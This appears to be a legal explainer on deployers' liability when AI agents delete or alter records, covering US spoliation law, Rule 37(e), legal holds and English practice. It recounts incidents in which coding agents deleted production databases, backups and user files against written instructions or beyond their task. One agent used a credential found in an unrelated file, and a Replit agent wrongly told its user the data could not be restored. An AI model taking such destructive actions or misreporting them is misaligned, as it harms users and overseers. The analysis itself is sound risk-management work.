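# Legal exposure when AI agents delete or alter records

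## How AI agents come to delete records, and which laws apply

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out actions in other systems without a person approving each step. It needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, to act in a mailbox, database or archive. A credential that lets an agent tidy records often lets it destroy them too. Since 2025, agents have destroyed many records that their users meant to keep.

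Nobody can sue or prosecute software, so liability falls on people and companies. It falls chiefly on the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access to records. It can also fall on a supplier, a company that provides the model, the agent product or the hosting platform. In law, "agent" also means a person or company that acts for another, the principal. Below, "legal agent" refers to that person or company. The law discussed is mainly that of the United States, with English and European rules included where the differences are instructive.

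### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the events about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a routine task in a staging environment, which is a test copy of the live system, it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used an API token, a key that lets one program send commands to another, which it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but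 Railway did not limit tokens by operation or environment, so this one could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, Railway's system required no confirmation, and about nine seconds later the production database was gone. The command also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

The most recent backup Crane could use at the time was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were at the counters of rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

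By Crane's account, the agent did all this against written instructions in both PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's standing instructions for its agent. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced a list of the rules it had broken. One was a rule against guessing, which fits because the agent had assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Another barred destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. That rule covers the act less clearly than the agent's list suggests, because git is a version-control program and deleting a storage volume is not a git command.

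The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warned that some of the details came from the chatbot itself. An explanation that a model writes after the event is new text, and it may be wrong about what the software did and why. An agent log is much better evidence. It is the deployer's own record of what an agent was told, what access it had and what it did. The Verge also reported that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, which Crane did not know when he wrote. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident database, gives the outage as 30 hours, but that figure may only reflect how long the outage had lasted when Crane wrote.

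### Other deletions

In a similar incident in July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent then told him he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded.

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy a set of files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. In the last, the test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, folders that only point to another place on the disk, in this case to the developer's live files. While clearing out the test copy, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the files they pointed to. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) puts the total at about 55,550 files,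 of which about 7,300 were due for deletion anyway and 48,218 belonged to the live project. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The developer described the incident in a Reddit post that is no longer online, and nobody has independently verified the account.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. While he was at lunch, it deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Baude published the story as a warning, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He recovered everything from Dropbox, the file-storage service. Cross (2026) explains in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that this was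 possible because Dropbox kept its own history of earlier versions, which the agent could not access. PocketOS had backups too, but the command that destroyed its data also deleted the backups.

AI agents can also delete email. *Guardrails and workflows*, a legal technology newsletter, links to a PC Mag report about a security researcher at Meta whose AI agent accidentally deleted her emails.

### Why agents delete records

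The causes differ, and with them the human decision that a court or regulator would examine afterwards.

Sometimes an agent carries out an instruction too broadly. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a blog series from Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes an investor named Nick Davidov who used Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. Baude's loss may have the same cause, but Cross notes that the reason remains unclear: the agent may have misread the request, its file tools may have had a bug, or its permissions may have been wider than Baude intended. In such cases the wording of the instruction becomes evidence, because "free up some space" leaves much more room for error than "delete temporary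 files".

The PocketOS and 48,000-file incidents both resulted from a mistake about which system was in use. The users' instructions clearly separated test data from live data, but their systems did not. One token worked in both environments, and the test folder led straight into the live one. In such cases, what a deployer knew or should have known about its own set-up matters more than what it told the agent. Crane says he had no idea how much the token could do and would never have stored it if he had known.

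Other agents destroy data while trying to fix their own mistakes. In August 2026 a developer asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent concluded it had put the backup in the wrong place and ran a command to remove it, which deleted the user's whole profile folder. Docker describes a similar case from November 2025. An agent had accidentally created a folder named with a tilde, which command lines on Unix-type systems read as the user's home directory. When the agent tried to delete the folder, its command deleted the home directory. Nobody in these cases had asked for a deletion, so a deployer can plausibly say that it did not foresee one, though that argument gets weaker with each incident the press reports.

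The remaining cause is an agent that keeps following a deletion schedule after a lawsuit begins. Most organisations lawfully delete old email and files on a schedule. An agent running that schedule will go on deleting as instructed until someone tells it to stop or takes away its access. The failure lies with whoever should have stepped in. Because nothing looks wrong, this kind of loss is less likely to make the news than a vanished database, and the published incidents probably understate how common it is.

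### Altered records

An agent can also damage a record by altering it. If there was a duty to preserve the record as evidence, courts treat this as spoliation, the same wrong as destroying it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, quoting a 2023 decision, defines spoliation to include the "destruction or significant alteration of evidence" as well as a failure to preserve it.

Alteration can be harder to notice than deletion. After a deletion, a search finds nothing, a link breaks, or a total comes out too low. An altered record still opens and still counts towards the total, and only a comparison with an earlier copy will show the change. The September incident partly illustrates this. According to InternetUA, the deletion spared git's index but destroyed the stored contents, so the program could still list thousands of file names, and anyone who checked only the list would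 have found it in order. Most backup systems discard old copies after a time, so the last good copy may have expired by the time someone spots an alteration.

### Four kinds of legal exposure

In civil litigation, a party that fails to preserve relevant evidence risks sanctions for spoliation. The duty to preserve applies once litigation is under way or reasonably anticipated, and organisations usually meet it with a legal hold, an instruction to suspend deletion of material relevant to the dispute. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the loss of electronically stored information (ESI), meaning data in any digital form. According to the law firm Sidley, a court may respond to prejudice whatever the party's intent, but it may impose the severe sanctions only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information's use in the litigation.

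Retention rules are statutes or regulations that require an organisation to keep specified records for a set time, whether or not there is a dispute. For US brokerages, the main one is Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A firm that loses a record it had to keep has generally broken the rule, even if the loss was an accident.

Criminal law has much stricter requirements for state of mind. The main federal statutes on destroying records punish people who act knowingly or corruptly, with the aim of obstructing an investigation or proceeding. The US Attorney General addressed AI in a memorandum of 3 December 2026. Its starting point, as Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, is that using AI does not change the elements of an offence, and that unexpected behaviour by a system does not by itself create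 criminal liability. Delegating a task to AI does not shield the people responsible, who are liable if they took part in the crime with the state of mind that the offence requires. For some offences, that includes wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding knowledge.

The companies involved and their customers can also bring private claims against one another. A contract claim usually requires only a broken promise, not fault, while a negligence claim requires a failure to take reasonable care. In the PocketOS case, Crane blames Cursor and Railway and says he has contacted lawyers. He could cite a reply from Railway's chief executive that such a deletion should not have been possible, though Railway could respond that its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The rental firms dealt only with PocketOS.

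An accidental deletion therefore exposes a deployer mainly to regulatory penalties, private claims and the milder measures courts can order in litigation. Severe sanctions and prosecution depend on evidence of what people knew and intended.

### What courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a case in which an AI agent deleted or altered evidence. The closest decisions come from two federal magistrate judges and concern information that an agent used or could read.

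In *Capconvert v. Brown*, a California trade secrets case, a temporary restraining order barred Benjamin Brown and his new company from using his former employer's information, or any AI agent developed with it. Brown said he had told his agent to stop working and to disable its scheduled jobs. The agent kept using the data, which he attributed to a background process that was still running. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), the court found in July that the defendants had violated the order, and held that Brown's distinction between his own conduct and the agent's "rings hollow". The court was also unpersuaded by his argument that he was a layman, because nothing suggested he had asked a technical expert whether his method of compliance would work.

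*Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided in Kansas on 2 December 2026, concerned a protective order that required a party to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting confidential files to an AI tool. Alan Tillman, who was representing himself, kept Airbnb's files on his own drive and gave an AI workspace access to the folder. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. The judge held that giving the program access amounted to submitting the files (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission under a protective order*).

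Both rulings depend on the wording of particular orders. The order in *Capconvert* expressly mentioned AI agents, which a general duty to preserve evidence does not. Still, each judge treated the decision to give an agent access, or to leave it running, as the party's own act. In *Capconvert*, an instruction to stop was no defence when the agent did not stop. A deployer whose agent ignored a legal hold would have to explain why its case is different.

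For deletion itself, one has to reason by analogy from employees, contractors and automatic deletion. Employers are commonly held responsible for records that their staff destroy in the course of their work. Law360's *Allianz Affiliate Hit With Sanctions Over Data Spoliation* reports that a New York federal court sanctioned a Bermuda-based insurer after its software vendor accidentally deleted relevant data. Automatic deletion led to a harsher finding in July 2026, in an insurance coverage dispute where the company H.D. Smith complained that its insurer, Cincinnati, had not suspended the automatic deletion of relevant files. Morgan Lewis' *Illinois federal court sanctions insurer for failing to preserve documents* (2026) describes the finding as one of intentional spoliation.

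Courts in such cases consider the state of mind of a person or a company, and the explanation for the loss can decide the outcome. EDRM's *Plaintiff Sold Her Cell Phone After Litigation Commenced* (2026) discusses a woman who sold her phone during her own lawsuit, against her lawyer's advice. The court found her conduct unreasonable but her reasons credible, so it found no intent to deprive, and she faced curative measures at most.

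None of the analogies fits an AI agent exactly. A lawyer can question an employee under oath about motives, but with an agent has only the log, if the deployer kept one, and whatever text the agent generates when asked. Unlike a contractor, an agent is not a separate company with its own assets and contract. Automatic deletion follows a rule that a person wrote in advance, but no rule or person had marked for deletion the volume that the PocketOS agent deleted.

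### The running example

In a hypothetical case, a brokerage gives an AI agent an administrator credential and asks it to cut storage costs. The agent deletes 40,000 emails, all less than three years old. It also overwrites 3,000 order records with compressed copies that lack the original time stamps. Of the deleted emails, 6,000 belong to two employees under a legal hold because a customer is suing the firm. The brokerage keeps snapshots, which are copies of its systems at a given moment, for 7 days. Someone notices the loss on day 12, five days after the last snapshot with the original records was deleted.

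The agent deleted the emails because it carried out an instruction too broadly. The brokerage asked it to cut storage costs, which deleting email does, but didn't specify which records had to be kept. The age of the emails matters because Rule 17a-4 requires brokerages to keep business communications for at least three years. That rule can apply to all 40,000 emails, while the duty to preserve evidence for the customer's lawsuit applies mainly to the 6,000 under the hold.

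The problem with the order records is harder to notice, because all 3,000 are still in place and a count would show nothing wrong. But if the customer claims that the firm executed an order late, the missing time stamps may be the most important evidence in the case. People who sent or received the emails may still have copies, but there is no other copy of a time stamp that existed only in the order system.

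## The duty to preserve evidence, and what counts as losing it

A court can sanction a party for losing evidence only if that party had a duty to keep it. The brokerage in the running example lost 40,000 emails, but the judge in the customer's lawsuit will mostly care about the 6,000 that belonged to the two employees under the legal hold. Suppose a search recovers 4,500 of those from their recipients and the other 1,500 cannot be recovered.

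American judges developed the duty to preserve evidence as part of the common law. The traditional sanction, an adverse inference, rests on the idea that someone who destroys evidence to keep it out of court probably expected it to hurt their case. Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) has governed what federal courts may do about lost electronically stored information (ESI). The rule creates no new duty and relies on the common-law one, according to the committee note reproduced with the text in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Rule 37. Failure to Make Disclosures or to Cooperate in Discovery; Sanctions*.

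### When the duty begins

The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation, which may be months before anyone files a claim. The best-known ruling on this is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* (Scheindlin, 2003), from a federal court in New York. Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, accused the bank UBS of sex discrimination. She filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in August 2001 and sued in February 2002, but the judge dated the bank's duty to April 2001. By then, staff were marking emails about her as privileged communications with a lawyer, although no lawyer had received them. Her supervisor later testified that a lawsuit had been in the back of his mind. Scheindlin noted that a firm does not usually have a duty to preserve evidence just because one or two employees foresee a claim, but she found that nearly everyone at UBS who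 dealt with Zubulake had foreseen one.

Under the committee note, courts should consider how much warning a party had that a lawsuit was likely and that the information would be relevant to it. They should also avoid judging in hindsight, because the first signs of a dispute seldom show what it will be about. *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a July 2026 client alert from the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, lists typical triggers for the duty to preserve, including a complaint, a third party's subpoena and a formal investigation order. A company's discovery that it may have a claim of its own also counts.

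The brokerage cannot dispute that its duty to preserve evidence had begun when the agent ran, because the customer had already sued. If the agent had run before anyone could foresee the dispute, Rule 37(e) would not apply. The firm might still have broken Rule 17a-4, but the committee cautioned that breaching a separate retention duty does not prove that a party breached the duty it owed in a particular lawsuit.

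### What the duty covers

A party must not destroy unique, relevant evidence that an opponent might use. The duty centres on the "key players", the employees likely to have relevant information, and keeping one copy of each document is enough. No company has to keep everything. Scheindlin thought that requirement would cripple large corporations, which are almost always in litigation.

Under her ruling, a company may generally go on recycling backup tapes that it keeps only for disaster recovery, but it must keep the tapes that hold key players' documents if it can identify those tapes and the documents are not available elsewhere. The brokerage's seven-day snapshots resemble such tapes. While the original emails existed, the firm could let the snapshots expire. Once the agent had deleted the emails, the snapshots held the firm's only complete copy, and they went on expiring because nobody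 had noticed the deletion.

The duty to preserve can also cover records that a legal hold omits. The brokerage's hold covered two employees' email and did not mention order records. But if the customer claims late execution, the records of that customer's orders are plainly relevant, and the firm had to preserve them even though the hold did not list them. Most of the other 3,000 order records concern other customers and probably fall outside the duty.

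Much of what a deployer must keep sits on a supplier's servers. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers material in a party's "possession, custody, or control". According to Subject to Inquiry, a blog of the law firm McGuireWoods, control includes data that the party has a legal right or practical ability to obtain. If the contract lets a deployer export its data, or the supplier will suspend deletion on request, a court may well hold the deployer responsible for the supplier's copy. PocketOS's database would meet this test easily because PocketOS ran its business from it every day, even though Railway stored it. Subject to Inquiry treats control as less certain for data inside an AI tool that a company merely licenses, because the company is further from the data than the tool's developer.

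### Why a legal hold may not reach an AI agent

Scheindlin held that once a party anticipates litigation, it must suspend routine deletion and issue a "litigation hold", another name for a legal hold. UBS issued the hold reasonably well but handled the suspension of deletion badly. Its lawyers told employees in August 2001 to keep relevant documents, and repeated the warning in meetings. But outside counsel didn't tell the bank's IT staff to stop recycling backup tapes until August 2002. Six tapes and part of a seventh went missing, and employees deleted some relevant emails.

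In a later ruling in the same case, Scheindlin described what lawyers must do to prevent this. They must learn the client's retention policies and how its systems store data, which means talking to IT staff about the "actual (as opposed to theoretical)" recycling of backups (quoted in *Zubulake V Court Grants Adverse Inference Instruction and Outlines Counsel's Role*, 2004). They must also ask the key players how they store information. Some UBS employees had kept separate computer files on Zubulake, and others had only paper printouts. Judges were still quoting these passages in 2026.

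A hold notice is addressed to people, so an AI agent assigned to free up storage does not act on it unless someone encodes the hold in the agent's instructions or, better, in its permissions. An agent with access to the whole mail system might even process the notice like any other email, without changing what it deletes.

A hold notice does not by itself stop ordinary deletion software or an AI agent. An administrator can find the ordinary software's deletion schedule and switch it off, but an agent asked to cut storage costs may have no such schedule, and people may not know it will delete email until it does. Whoever carries out a hold therefore has to find out which software can delete the records as well as which is scheduled to.

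Holds also fail when a person misunderstands a system. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, has an internal tool called ChatExplorer that sends staff prompts to OpenAI's models. Its in-house lawyers ordered a hold on the tool's logs. According to an alert from Kilpatrick Townsend, the employee responsible for carrying out the hold believed the system kept logs for a year, but it kept them for 90 days, and some were lost. The alert also quotes a 2024 Delaware decision, *Goldstein v. Denner*, in which the court said that "simply circulating a litigation hold is not enough". The organisation must make sure that recipients understand the hold and that routine deletion stops.

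In the running example, the two employees may have followed the hold perfectly. The failure was in communication between the lawyers who issued it and the person who gave the agent an administrator credential. That person may never have heard of the lawsuit.

### The four conditions of Rule 37(e)

Rule 37(e) applies only if four conditions are met:

1. The information "should have been preserved in the anticipation or conduct of litigation".
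2. It is lost.
3. The loss occurred because a party "failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it".
4. It "cannot be restored or replaced through additional discovery".

If one condition is missing, the court can impose nothing under the rule.

All four were present in *Gregory v. State of Montana* (Collins, 2024), a case about parking-lot camera footage decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Carrie Gregory said that a probation officer had injured her arm during her son's arrest. A camera had recorded the encounter, and four days later her lawyer asked an official, Wayne Bye, for the footage. Bye assumed that the system kept recordings for 30 days. He filmed a playback on his phone, but the copy was too poor to show clearly what happened. The power cord for the office's CD burner was missing, so he bought another, but the files were too large for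 a CD. By the time he tried flash drives, the system had deleted the original because it kept footage for only 17 days.

Nobody in the office wanted the video to disappear, and Bye had tried several times to save it. Collins still found the State's argument that it had taken reasonable steps "wholly unpersuasive". The State should have promptly found out how long the system kept recordings and copied the footage in time, and the poor-quality phone copy did not satisfy its duty.

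In *Smith v. BNSF*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana decided in October 2025, a motion against the railway failed on the first condition. A train had killed a woman walking on the track. The railway kept about three and a half minutes of video from the locomotive, showing both the track and the engineer. Her family wanted many more hours, to show that the engineer had been unfit to work. The judge held that the railway could not have foreseen that the engineer's condition over a full day would become a main issue. It helped the railway's case that it had followed its own guidelines on how much video to save, but the judge warned that following them would not always be enough.

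The brokerage has few grounds to dispute this condition for the 6,000 emails, since its own lawyers put them under the hold. Holds often cover more than the duty to preserve requires, so it could show that some of the emails were irrelevant. Claiming that a whole mailbox was irrelevant would be awkward after telling its owner to keep everything.

The second condition is loss, and information missing from one place is not necessarily lost. The committee note points out that digital information often exists in several locations, so losing one copy may do no harm. The 4,500 emails found with their recipients are gone from the brokerage's system, but the customer can still get their text, so only the remaining 1,500 are completely lost.

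### What reasonable steps might mean for an AI agent

The third condition is the hardest to apply to AI agents. Subject to Inquiry observed in August 2026 that courts do not appear to have addressed what steps are reasonable when AI is involved. The committee note, however, supports arguments on both sides.

A deployer would begin by citing the committee's statement that the rule "does not call for perfection". The rule does not apply when information is lost despite reasonable steps, and the committee gave the examples of a flooded computer room, a failed cloud service and a malicious software attack. An agent that deletes mailboxes nobody asked it to touch is only weakly comparable to these, because the deployer chose the agent and gave it the credential. The committee also said that courts may need to ask how far a party knew of such risks and protected against them, and by late 2026 few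 companies could claim not to know of the risks from agents.

The deployer might next rely on the "routine, good-faith operation" of its systems. Under the version of the rule in force from 2006 to 2015, courts could not normally sanction a party under the rules for losses that resulted from such operation. Now it is only one factor in judging whether the party took reasonable steps to preserve the data. The 2006 committee note, which the e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reprints, described routine operation as the ways in which systems are "generally designed, programmed, and implemented" to meet a party's needs. It added that computers often overwrite data without the operator's knowledge. An agent running the company's normal deletion schedule fits this description, but one that decides on its own that 40,000 emails are the easiest thing to remove fits it poorly, since nobody designed the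 system to do that. Even where the operation is routine, a party may have to step in once it has a duty to preserve, according to both notes.

Cost matters too. The committee told courts to consider proportionality and to be sensitive to a party's resources and its experience of litigation. A small company with one developer could cite this guidance to defend its limited precautions. The guidance would not help a brokerage with a compliance department and a lawsuit already under way, especially since it only had to deny the agent access to two mailboxes.

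Much would then depend on what the brokerage did before it started the agent. If it did nothing to protect the held mailboxes, it almost certainly fails the condition. If it told the agent in writing to leave them alone, the outcome is less certain. A written instruction is a step, but an opponent would point out that the PocketOS agent deleted a database despite written instructions. If the brokerage had locked the mailboxes and the agent had got around the lock with a credential left in an unrelated file, the firm would have a respectable defence. The parties would then argue over whether leaving the credential there was careless.

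What the brokerage did after the deletion also matters. Bye lost the video because he did not know about a 17-day limit. The brokerage had set its own seven-day limit, but it did not discover the deletion until day 12. The customer would argue that a firm with a legal hold in force should check an agent's work before the last good copy expires. If someone had checked on day 6, the firm could have restored the emails from a snapshot, and there would be nothing to sanction.

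### Restoring or replacing what is gone

Under the fourth condition, a court first looks for another source of the information. It can order discovery from sources that would normally be too difficult to search, and decide who pays. If the search succeeds, the committee wrote, "no further measures should be taken". The effort should match the importance of the information, so a party need not rebuild a server to recover routine meeting invitations.

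For most purposes, Rule 37(e) therefore does not apply to the 4,500 recovered emails, though the brokerage will probably have to pay for finding them. The customer could object that a recipient's copy lacks some information, such as who received a blind copy or which folder the employee had filed the email in. Those details rarely matter, but when they do, the recovered copy is only a partial replacement. In *Smith v. BNSF*, the judge accepted that data from the train's event recorder might replace at least some of the missing video, but acknowledged that it did not supply everything the family wanted.

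The 1,500 missing emails, a quarter of the total, may include a disproportionate share of internal messages. Messages to customers and other firms survive in outside mailboxes, but messages between the two employees existed only in the brokerage's system, where the agent could have deleted both copies. Internal messages are often the most candid, so the customer may well have wanted the unrecoverable emails most.

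### Altered records

The order records raise a different problem, because Rule 37(e) covers only lost information and all 3,000 records still exist. A federal magistrate judge in New York faced a similar argument in *CAT3 v. Black Lineage* in January 2016, a few weeks after the current rule took effect.

CAT3 owned the clothing brand SLAMXHYPE and accused Black Lineage of copying it with the name FLASHXHYPE. It mattered whether Black Lineage had known of the older brand. CAT3 produced an email in which its employee's address ended in "@slamxhype.com", but in the copy Black Lineage's president had received, the address ended in "@ecko.com". According to K&L Gates' *Magistrate Judge Applies Newly Amended Rule 37(e), Addresses Threshold Question*, a forensic analyst then found that each of the emails in question had a deleted near-duplicate with different addresses for some senders and recipients.

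CAT3 argued that nothing was missing because both versions existed and the parties merely disagreed about which was accurate. The judge rejected this argument because two conflicting versions cast doubt on the authenticity of both. The second version was therefore not an adequate substitute for an unaltered original. He found that the information was lost and that changing the addresses was hardly consistent with taking reasonable steps to preserve it.

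CAT3's expert also offered innocent explanations, including a migration between email systems, but the judge preferred the evidence of deliberate human action. A deployer that blames an agent for an alteration will need better technical evidence than CAT3 had.

It is unclear how far the ruling reaches beyond deliberate tampering. *Federal Court Offers Clues*, a commentary by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, notes that the judge seemed to treat loss and prejudice as the same thing. It interprets the decision as covering cases with solid evidence that someone manipulated the data. The brokerage's agent did not manipulate data in that sense.

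The customer, however, has a simpler argument than the one in *CAT3*. Time stamps are themselves information, and they are missing from the only version of the records, so the customer does not have to argue that having two competing versions counts as a loss. The brokerage would do better to dispute how much the time stamps matter, or to look for the same times in another source, such as the records of the exchange that executed the orders.

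### Prejudice and curative measures

When all four conditions are met and the loss has prejudiced another party, Rule 37(e)(1) allows the court to order measures to cure the harm. It requires no bad intent, so it is the relevant provision for most accidental deletions by AI agents. The severe sanctions in Rule 37(e)(2), such as an adverse inference or dismissal of the case, do require bad intent. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), an article in the journal *Judicature*, traces this division to the public consultation on the rule, where many people asked the drafters to focus on curing harm when there was no bad faith.

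Prejudice depends on how important the missing information was, which can be hard to judge once the information is gone. The committee declined to put the burden of proof on either side. It thought that making the innocent party prove prejudice might be unfair when the lost content is hard to establish, but might be reasonable when plenty of other evidence survives.

Some courts demand more from the party complaining about lost evidence. OpenAI and Microsoft's complaint about the lost ChatExplorer logs failed because the court found the logs irrelevant. Kilpatrick Townsend reports that the court relied on an earlier New York decision that requires the complaining party to show that the missing information would "affirmatively support" its claim. That is hard to show for a party that has never seen the material. In the running example, the customer could use replies in surviving threads and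 testimony from the two employees to reconstruct what the 1,500 emails were about.

Measures under (e)(1) must be "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", but judges have wide discretion within that limit. A judge may let the parties present evidence about the loss and may tell the jury to weigh it with the other evidence. The judge may also bar evidence that the lost information might have contradicted. In *Zubulake*, Scheindlin made UBS pay for questioning several witnesses again. In *CAT3*, the court barred the plaintiffs from relying on their version of the emails to show that Black Lineage had notice of the brand, and ordered them to pay the defendants' costs of proving the misconduct.

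This suggests that the brokerage would pay for a second round of depositions and for the customer's motion. The jury could hear that the firm's agent deleted the emails. A judge could also stop the firm from using the compressed copies of the order records to show that it executed the order on time. Forbidding the firm to defend itself on timing at all would probably go too far. The committee's example of an improper (e)(1) measure was a ban on all evidence for a party's "central or only claim or defense", because such a ban has the effect of a severe sanction.

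### Powers outside the rule

Federal judges also have inherent power, independent of any particular rule, to punish abuse of the court process. If they could use it freely for lost ESI, the intent requirement would give a careless deployer little protection.

For several years, some judges did use their inherent authority. *Significant Sanctions Ruling by the Ninth Circuit Rejects Inherent Authority* (Rosenthal and Moore, 2024) notes a number of such decisions. *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC* (D. Ariz. 2022) lists courts that had sanctioned the loss of electronically stored information without working through the requirements of Rule 37(e). One had ordered adverse inference instructions based on negligence, a standard the 2015 amendment rejected.

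In *Gregory*, the trial judge found that Montana had been reckless, but not grossly negligent or wilful. He used the court's inherent authority to tell the jury that the officer's use of excessive force was already established, and the jury awarded Gregory $75,000. The Ninth Circuit reversed in an opinion by Judge Collins, holding that Rule 37(e) displaces inherent authority for the losses and sanctions it covers, and that recklessness is not enough for a severe sanction. The same reasoning would help the brokerage. A judge might find it reckless to give an agent an administrator credential over mailboxes under a hold, but in the Ninth Circuit that finding alone could not justify an adverse inference.

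A party that destroys evidence may face sanctions or claims outside Rule 37(e). In *CAT3* the judge said he could have used inherent authority to sanction bad-faith spoliation even if the rule had not applied. According to a Duke University case summary, a 2017 ruling in Washington, D.C., held that the rule bars the use of inherent authority "at least" where no other source can supply the information. On that reading, a party that deliberately destroyed emails and was caught only because copies survived elsewhere could still face sanctions outside the rule. The committee also preserved any separate claim for damages that state law allows for spoliation.

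### The agent's own prompts, outputs and logs

Using an AI agent also creates records, including the prompts it received, the text it produced and the log of its actions. If these are relevant to a dispute, the duty to preserve covers them as it does any other electronically stored information (ESI). The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend found no court that had created a special standard for AI.

The most far-reaching orders came in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. OpenAI normally deleted certain ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused a few days later. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan recount in *New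 York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that she considered it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate. On 9 October she approved an agreement that ended the continuing duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and continue preserving data for selected accounts.

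OpenAI was a defendant, and the logs bore directly on the claims against it. *Subject to Inquiry* concedes that a company that only uses an AI tool is in a different position. Few litigants could expect an order that broad. Still, the orders show that a supplier's standard deletion period, and even a conflict with privacy law, may not excuse losing relevant data.

For the brokerage, the agent's log became important evidence when the firm discovered the deletion. The log may record which emails the agent deleted and what instruction it was following, and both bear on whether the firm's steps were reasonable. If a supplier holds the log and deletes it after 30 days, and the firm notices the missing emails on day 12, it has 18 days left to preserve the log. Any conversation in which staff ask the agent to explain its actions is also potential evidence, and it may not be privileged. In October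 2025 the court in the OpenAI litigation ruled that a spreadsheet of employees' ChatGPT prompts and outputs was not privileged because it contained no legal advice, even though in-house lawyers had supposedly asked for it.

Kilpatrick Townsend advises companies to name prompts, outputs, logs and metadata in legal hold notices, find out how long each AI platform keeps them, and export whatever the platform will not retain. The advice covers preserving what AI systems record but not stopping an agent from deleting other records, so a company could follow all of it and still leave an agent able to empty a mailbox under a hold.

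### The English approach

English practice directions, which supplement the rules of court, set out preservation steps in more detail than Rule 37(e). The duty arises once litigation is contemplated, and Practice Direction 31B requires solicitors to tell their clients about it. According to Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026), Practice Direction 57AD, which applies in the Business and Property Courts, requires a party to suspend relevant deletion processes, notify relevant employees and former employees in writing, and take reasonable steps to prevent "agents or third parties" from deleting documents held on its behalf.

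"Agents" in that passage means legal agents. The provision would cover a hosting company such as Railway, as an agent or as a third party. An AI agent is neither, so it fits better under the duty to suspend deletion processes, which applies to whatever software does the deleting. An English court could therefore easily ask why the brokerage left its agent running on the two mailboxes.

In the English case *Provimi v Stour Bay* (2022), a company permanently deleted potentially relevant documents under its retention policy because an in-house lawyer unfamiliar with common-law procedure had misunderstood the advice on what to keep and had put no litigation hold in place. Lewis Silkin concludes that telling someone to keep "relevant" documents is not enough unless that person understands what "relevant" means. The same problem arises with an agent told only to keep anything relevant to litigation.

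When a failure to preserve evidence has caused prejudice, English courts have imposed costs penalties, ordered forensic recovery of deleted data, drawn adverse inferences and, in serious cases, struck out a claim or defence. Lewis Silkin does not mention any requirement like the American one that a party must have intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A careless deployer may therefore be at greater risk of an adverse inference in London than in a US federal court, although Lewis Silkin knew of no English decision on preserving AI records as of August 2026.

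Lawyers in the two countries also differ on AI tools that staff use without permission. Lewis Silkin thinks an employer will often have no duty to preserve the data from these tools unless it is stored on devices the employer controls. Subject to Inquiry warns American companies that even data from free consumer accounts may be subject to preservation and discovery. An employee who connects a personal AI agent to a work mailbox would test both views, because the emails belong to the employer but the only log of their deletion may be in the employee's private account.

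## Who answers for what an AI agent deletes

Only a party to a lawsuit can owe the duty to preserve evidence, and software cannot be a party. To hold a deployer responsible for an AI agent's deletion, a court therefore needs a reason to treat the deletion as the deployer's act. If the AI agent is a tool, the deletion is the act of whoever used it. If the law treats it like a legal agent, the deployer is its principal and is responsible for what it did within the scope of its authority. If it is an independent actor, nobody else is responsible for the deletion.

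A court hardly needs a theory of liability when an AI agent does what its user asked. The theories give different results when the agent does something its instructions forbade, as the agent at PocketOS did.

### The AI agent as a tool

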